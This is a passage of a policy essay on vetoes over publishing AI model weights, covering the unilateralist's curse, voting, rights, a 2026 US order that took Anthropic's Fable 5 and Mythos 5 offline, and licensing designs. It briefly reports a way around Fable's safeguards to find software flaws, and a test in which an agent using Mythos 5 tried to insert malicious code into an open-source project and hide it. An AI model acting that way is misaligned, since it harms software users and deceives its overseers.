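A closed provider could offer more privacy. Zuckerberg wants personal AI agents to have a mode in which even Meta cannot see what people tell them, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. Mattheij would still have to trust the company to build this mode properly and keep offering it, whereas with a local model he can disconnect the machine from the internet.

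Individuals therefore gain most from models that a veto limited to the most capable ones would not affect. The largest models mainly benefit organisations and hosting providers, while individuals gain indirectly through lower prices and more choice. As hardware improves, individuals will be able to run larger models themselves, so a veto that kept the same threshold for years would take more from them than it would today.

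### The unilateralist's curse

If each developer decides alone, the public is at the mercy of whichever one is most optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers have models with the same dangerous skill, and publishing any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the matter carefully and has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging a release safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

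1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

In the example, the chance of a bad release is 40%, eight times any single developer's error rate, even though no developer is greedy or careless. Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later ruined large areas of farmland.

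An approval body can make the opposite mistake just as often, by blocking a release that would do more good than harm. If ten approvers must all agree and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block such a release 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used this power to keep new countries out of the United Nations.

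A developer could face the same problem even if no single body requires unanimity. If it needs permission from a licensing office, an export bureau, a testing institute and an international panel, and each wrongly refuses 5% of good releases, about 19% of good releases will be blocked. But this mistake is easier to correct than a bad release, because the developer can apply again.

Majority voting does far better than either extreme. The table assumes that ten people vote, each is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, and publication needs at least six votes.

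| Rule | Chance of publishing a bad release | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |
| At least six must agree | 3 in a million | 64 in a million |

The two figures for majority rule differ because a five–five tie counts as a refusal.

These tiny numbers depend on the errors being independent, which in practice they would not be. The ten approvers would read the same test results, consult many of the same experts and perhaps answer to the same government. If the standard tests miss a danger, everyone who relies on them will miss it too. Suppose this happens with one dangerous model in a hundred. Majority rule would then approve at least 1% of dangerous models, or 10,000 in a million instead of 3. If the ten always made the same mistakes, all three rules would fail 5% of the time, as often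 as a single approver. An approval body therefore gains more from having members who use different tests and have different backgrounds than from adding members.

Developers could also avoid the unilateralist's curse without a vote by requiring a higher estimate of a release's value before they publish. A developer whose rivals are holding back similar models should suspect that it is overestimating that value. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, where each estimate has a typical error of 1, each of two developers should publish only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if it estimates the value at more than 1. The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse affects people who ignore their own fallibility. But the calculation assumes that developers care only about the common good and know roughly how many others face the same choice.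 A company that hopes to win customers by publishing first has a reason not to make this adjustment.

A national veto may only move the problem from developers to countries. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if each country follows its own laws, the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Even an American approval body with a perfect voting rule could not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.

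*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history favours people who acted without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that the record might look that way, and had discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among them would have stopped him. One reply to the objection is that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Another is that societies may once have discouraged independent action so heavily that a bias towards it did some good. Neither reply answers Ellsberg's case, which is a reason to worry about giving the vote only to insiders, since the wider public might have voted to publish.

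### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues first consider a vote among those able to take the action, which for model weights would mean the leading developers. They point out that such a vote leaves out anyone who could have built the capability but thought it too dangerous. A company that decided not to train a model with expert skill in virology would have no vote, while rivals that trained one would. They also imagine three actors voting two to one for a project opposed by almost all of the millions of people it affects.

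In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the people affected by a decision should have a vote on it. A group cannot decide democratically who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who votes on that question. Membership could instead depend on whose interests a decision affects, but that depends on what the voters choose, so Goodin concluded that the group must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepted that this could mean giving almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

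Giving a say to everyone a decision could affect is a fairly good fit for the release of a model that could help start a pandemic, though it sounds absurd for most decisions. It would also include people whom a refusal would harm, such as patients whose hospital could have used the model to repair its software.

Since eight billion people cannot all study test results, Seger and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample by lot, from one region or the whole world, and letting its members question experts before they decide. Because the members do not choose themselves, they have a better claim to speak for the public than participants in a consultation that anyone may join. They would have difficulty judging evidence too dangerous to share, but they could decide in advance how large a risk of an epidemic people should accept and leave experts to judge whether a particular model exceeds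 that limit.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes milestones for judging how democratic such arrangements are. It cites Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. Both asked members of the public for their views, but neither gave the public power to stop a release.

Being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a vote on it. Nozick imagines four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her decision matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. A rival company that loses customers to an open model is in much the same position as the rejected suitors. People who might be killed with the model's help have a much stronger claim, because their lives are at stake and they have a right not to be endangered without good reason.

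### Whether a vote can justify a restraint

Mill would have distrusted a worldwide vote as much as a national one. In *On Liberty* he warned of the "tyranny of the majority" and observed that in a nation said to govern itself, the people who exercise power are not always the people subject to it. Most voters are content with a closed chatbot and would lose little if a ban took private models away from dissidents or from Mattheij's firm. So they might vote for the ban to prevent a slight danger, or because they disapprove of what a few people do with such models.

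The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a way to limit what such votes can do. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he described rights as trumps, meaning that a benefit to the community as a whole is not normally enough reason to stop someone from doing what they have a right to do. On this view, making the country slightly richer or more orderly would not justify suppressing a dissident's writing. Dworkin also distinguished what voters want for themselves from what they want for other people. A voter who fears an epidemic is asking for protection, but an approval body should give no weight to a voter's mere dislike of strangers using uncensored models, because that preference is about controlling what those strangers do.

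But Dworkin denied that people have a general right to liberty. A city needs only an ordinary reason to make a street one-way, even though this restricts drivers. If a commercial release of weights is more like driving than like political speech, a majority needs only an ordinary reason to regulate it. Even where a real right is at stake, he thought a government might override it to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe. Both grounds could apply to a veto on a model that would give beginners serious help with a pathogen, but neither would apply to a veto meant to protect an American company's market share.

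A vote cannot by itself authorise the kind of prior restraint the objection condemns. England's Licensing Act imposed prior restraint with Parliament's approval, and the First Amendment mainly restrains elected legislatures. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), which concerned schoolchildren who refused to salute the flag, the US Supreme Court said that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". A global assembly's disagreement will not persuade someone who thinks publishing weights is such a right.

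Voting has a proper role when the reasons for a restraint are already good enough. People can use evidence to estimate how dangerous a model is, but not to settle whether a better open model is worth a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic. Reasonable people disagree about that, and someone has to decide. The people who bear the risk, or representatives they can remove, have a better claim to decide than a developer who stands to profit.

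The limit on majorities also counts against publication. Suppose most people would gain from a release, but people with weakened immune systems would bear most of the danger from a disease someone might use the model to create. Majority approval would not answer their objection to the release, just as it would not answer the dissident's objection to a ban.

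## How an approval system limits or invites arbitrary power

Even when a majority has good reasons for a veto, the officials who carry it out may use it to favour one company, punish a critic or protect themselves from blame. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two AI models offline for 18 days. The case shows how officials behaved when they could block a release they thought dangerous, but it does not test a veto on publishing weights, because both models were closed.

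### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most capable AI models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

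A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it until further notice to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Britain's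 AI Security Institute lost access while it was still testing them.

The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify flaws in software. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix it, and that it had revealed only a few minor flaws that people already knew about.

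Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers for a company that sued over the order, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

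Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports more than 100 approved companies and agencies. The controls stayed in place for everyone else (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

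By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its models, reports of serious misuse and computing power for government tests. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for judging either.

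Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal-software company, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, and its product relied on Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond the export-control statute, among other laws. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms, so no court ruled on the order. Officials can therefore impose a short restraint, get what they want and lift it before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

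### Why the order looked arbitrary

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking capabilities.

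None of this proves that the order was retaliation. An appeals court panel later sided with the Pentagon in the supply-chain dispute, and in October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The models could also cause harm. MacCarthy describes a British test in which an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done. But the June order had locked out the institute that reported this, among other users.

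Representative Sam Liccardo and three other members of Congress, a group split evenly between the two parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what standard the department had used, who could restore access, how long that would take, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. A developer would need answers to all of these questions to know whether its next model was safe from a similar order.

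Other companies noticed what had happened. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. It received approval for a wide release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a scheme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse. The think tank accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos, but it objects to one president holding this power in secret. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary scheme's rules in August but still had not published them in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

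Libertarians share the concern. Writing for the Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) says that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that Lutnick said of Anthropic in September, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." That sounds more like a judgment of the company's loyalty than of its model's safety.

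### Export law and published weights

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis uncertain. One regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. A foreigner who uses Fable receives answers, not the weights or source code, and officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January the House of Representatives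 passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the rules did not already cover it.

The government could reply that access to a model gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. He thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, but that Congress needs to replace it with proper standards and a defined process.

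Sending someone the weights is much closer to an export. But the export rules exclude software and technology that are available to the public without restrictions on redistribution, including files on an open website. A developer can therefore take weights outside the rules by publishing them.

The January 2025 rule kept this exclusion. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, except those weaker than the best open models. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this approach to guarding a factory while the blueprints are online. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, including the category that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

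The exclusion for published material is only a regulation, and officials have already made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software remains under the export rules, as do files for 3D-printing guns. Officials could add model weights to these exceptions. They might also send a developer a letter while its weights are still private, though no court has decided whether such a letter could stop a first publication.

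Export law would be a poor basis for a veto, even if the courts allowed it, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review of federal agencies. A developer challenging a veto would have to show that officials had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that their decision was unreasonable.

### What courts require of a licensing scheme

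In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's film censors. The state admitted that the film would have received a licence, but prosecuted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Under Maryland's law, a cinema owner who was refused a licence had to start a court case himself, and the judges had no deadline for a prompt decision. In one earlier case, the first ruling had taken four months.

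The Court did not forbid film licensing, but it set conditions:

- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
- If the censor wants to stop the film, the censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect it.
- The court must then decide promptly.

Other cases deal with the standard officials apply. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), which concerned a civil-rights march, the Court required permit rules to have "narrow, objective, and definite standards". In 1988 it struck down an Ohio city's rule that let the mayor attach whatever conditions he thought necessary to permits for newspaper boxes. The Court did not require proof that the mayor had punished a critical newspaper, because an editor might soften coverage to avoid trouble. If a developer needed a permit from an official with as much discretion as Lutnick had, it might likewise soften its model's political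 answers.

Later cases relaxed some of Freedman's conditions. In a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses in Dallas, the leading opinion did not require the city to go to court first, partly because a business whose survival depends on a licence has a strong reason to sue. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), about permits for large events in parks, the Court required clear standards and court review but not Freedman's special court procedure, because officials were not judging what anyone would say.

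If weights are speech, an office that rejected models for the opinions in their output would have to meet all of Freedman's conditions. An office that considered only whether a model helps beginners make a pathogen might be closer to Chicago's park office. If weights are not speech, neither case applies directly, but there are still practical reasons to follow Vagle and build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. A court that decided weights are speech could strike down a scheme without them, and an unfair refusal harms a developer just as much whether or not weights are speech.

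Mark and Scher reach similar conclusions about what a licence for models needs: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. They suggest adapting existing systems for approving aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants, but those systems fit awkwardly with a burden of proof on the government. A drug company must prove to officials that its drug is safe and effective, whereas under Freedman the censor must prove the case for a ban. A law on weights could combine the two by requiring the developer to supply the test results and officials to prove the danger.

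Deadlines are harder to set for weights than for films, because a censor can watch a film in two hours, while a laboratory trial with beginners takes much longer. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a slow office could let out weights that nobody can recall. If it counts as refusal, officials can veto a model by doing nothing. One solution is to start the review period when the developer submits complete test results, and to extend it only if a judge agrees that officials have found a specific danger. In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to go to court and the courts 60 days to decide. Similar limits would be tolerable for a model that stays useful for a year, but burdensome for one that a rival will overtake within three months.

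The June order would have failed nearly every part of these tests. Lutnick gave no standard or end date and made Anthropic apply for permission. He also repeated features of the encryption rules that the Ninth Circuit had rejected in Bernstein's case.

### Five designs compared

The table compares five ways to control releases. The licensing and testing rows assume that lawmakers include the safeguards above.

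| Design | Who decides | Standard | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary order | A senior official | Whatever the official considers a security risk | Immediate, with no fixed end | Very limited |
| Statutory licence | An agency | Criteria in the law | Fixed deadline | Prompt court review |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | An agency, using test results | Published danger thresholds | Weeks or months | Another test, then a court |
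| Notice without a veto | The developer | Its own judgment, after hearing from officials | Fixed waiting period | None needed |
| Audits of developers | The developer, with outside auditors checking | Its safety plan and any legal minimum | No wait for permission | Court review of any penalty |

A discretionary order is quick, which could be valuable in an emergency. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It would apply the same limits to orders against open-weight models. But for those models, an emergency order works only before publication. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, Lutnick could not have recalled them with his letter three days later. Because officials cannot reverse publication, they have more reason to refuse approval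 at the start, which makes independent review of refusals more important for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Amodei has proposed mandatory testing. In an essay published days before the June order, he argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors find it poses unacceptable risks, provided the law prevents political favouritism. In July he said the testing should cover both open and closed models. The technology blog Techdirt objected that this amounts to a ban on open models.

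Whether Techdirt is right depends on the test a model must pass. If the developer must show that nobody can remove the model's refusals, almost every open model will fail, however harmless it is. It would be fairer to remove the refusals first and then measure whether the model gives serious help with a mass-casualty weapon. Most models would pass, including many that could write a fraudulent email. A small developer might still be unable to afford the test, so a public laboratory would have to run it cheaply or the law would have to exempt less capable models.

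MacCarthy rejects the argument that testing open models is pointless because users can remove their safeguards. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. This is true, but the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who does this. A better answer is to test the open model with its refusals removed.

Notice without a veto restricts developers less. A developer tells officials about a model, lets them test it and waits for a fixed period, then decides for itself whether to publish. Security teams can use the wait to repair their systems. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, because attackers can do a lot of damage while defenders are still installing repairs. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 gave defenders a short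 head start. But notice can't stop a developer from publishing after it hears about a serious danger. Notice can also turn into an unofficial veto if officials have other ways to punish the company, and OpenAI probably had this in mind when it limited GPT-5.6.

Audits check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required annual audits. An auditor has less power than a licensing office and usually less political interest in the result. But the developer often chooses and pays the auditor, and an audit after publication cannot undo a mistake. Audits would help most if they checked the testing process before the developer released any weights.

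The European Union combines several of these designs. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. No one needs permission to publish weights. The Commission can later fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, and the developer can challenge the decision in court. Withdrawal works better for closed models, since copies of published weights would stay in use.

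China regulates public AI services more tightly than the publication of weights. Rules from 2023 require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The chatbot must also uphold "core socialist values", which is the kind of vague political standard that liberals fear a licensing office would apply. These rules do not cover developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, so they do not by themselves stop such developers from posting weights on a foreign website. China also controls exports of some technologies, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave it influence over any sale of TikTok. It could restrict the export of weights in a similar way.

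### When other countries publish anyway

While Fable and Mythos were offline, anyone could still download Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's tests were right, a hacker could have used that model to do everything in Amazon's report. The order therefore prevented very little of the specific harm that prompted it, while lawful users lost access to two much better models.

A national veto on publishing weights would face the same problem whenever a foreign developer had a comparable model. MacCarthy, who would enforce a ban through hosting sites and cloud companies, compares it to gun control, which can reduce deaths even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is weak in one respect, because smugglers have to bring in each gun, while one leaked file can supply everyone. A ban would still keep ordinary companies from using a model and might stop careless attackers who cannot run it themselves,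 but it would do less to stop a foreign government's hackers, who have their own machines.

If foreign developers can publish equally capable models, the claim that a national veto is necessary is weaker, though how much weaker depends on timing. Suppose a new American model can break into hospital networks, defenders need six months to repair them, and a Chinese developer will publish an equal model in two months. If the United States blocks publication and defenders start work at once, hospitals are exposed for four months instead of six. That may justify a two-month delay. After the Chinese release, continuing to block the American model protects almost nobody and prevents American researchers from studying it.

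A law could end a refusal automatically once someone publishes a comparable model anywhere in the world. The January 2025 export rule's exception for weaker closed models was similar. Officials would have to compare the models on the specific danger at issue, because a foreign model might match the American one at hacking but not at biology. Without such a limit, a veto would be hard to defend as necessary, and people would have reason to suspect that it really protected companies that sell closed models.

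But if every government reasons that someone else will publish anyway, none will block publication. The United States and China could both prefer that neither country publish a model useful for making pathogens, yet both allow it because neither trusts the other to wait. The agreement with China that MacCarthy wants could solve this problem. He would give China a reason to join by requiring safety tests for any model sold in the United States, open or closed, and he hoped that talks planned for September would be a start.

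An effective agreement would make a government's veto more useful but also more dangerous. At present, if one government blocks a model for political reasons, people may still be able to download a foreign equivalent, which limits the damage an unfair official can do. If all the countries with leading developers enforced one another's refusals, that alternative would disappear. The agreement would therefore need to limit refusals to a few specific dangers, require each government to publish its reasons as far as safety allows, and let a developer appeal to someone outside the government that refused it.
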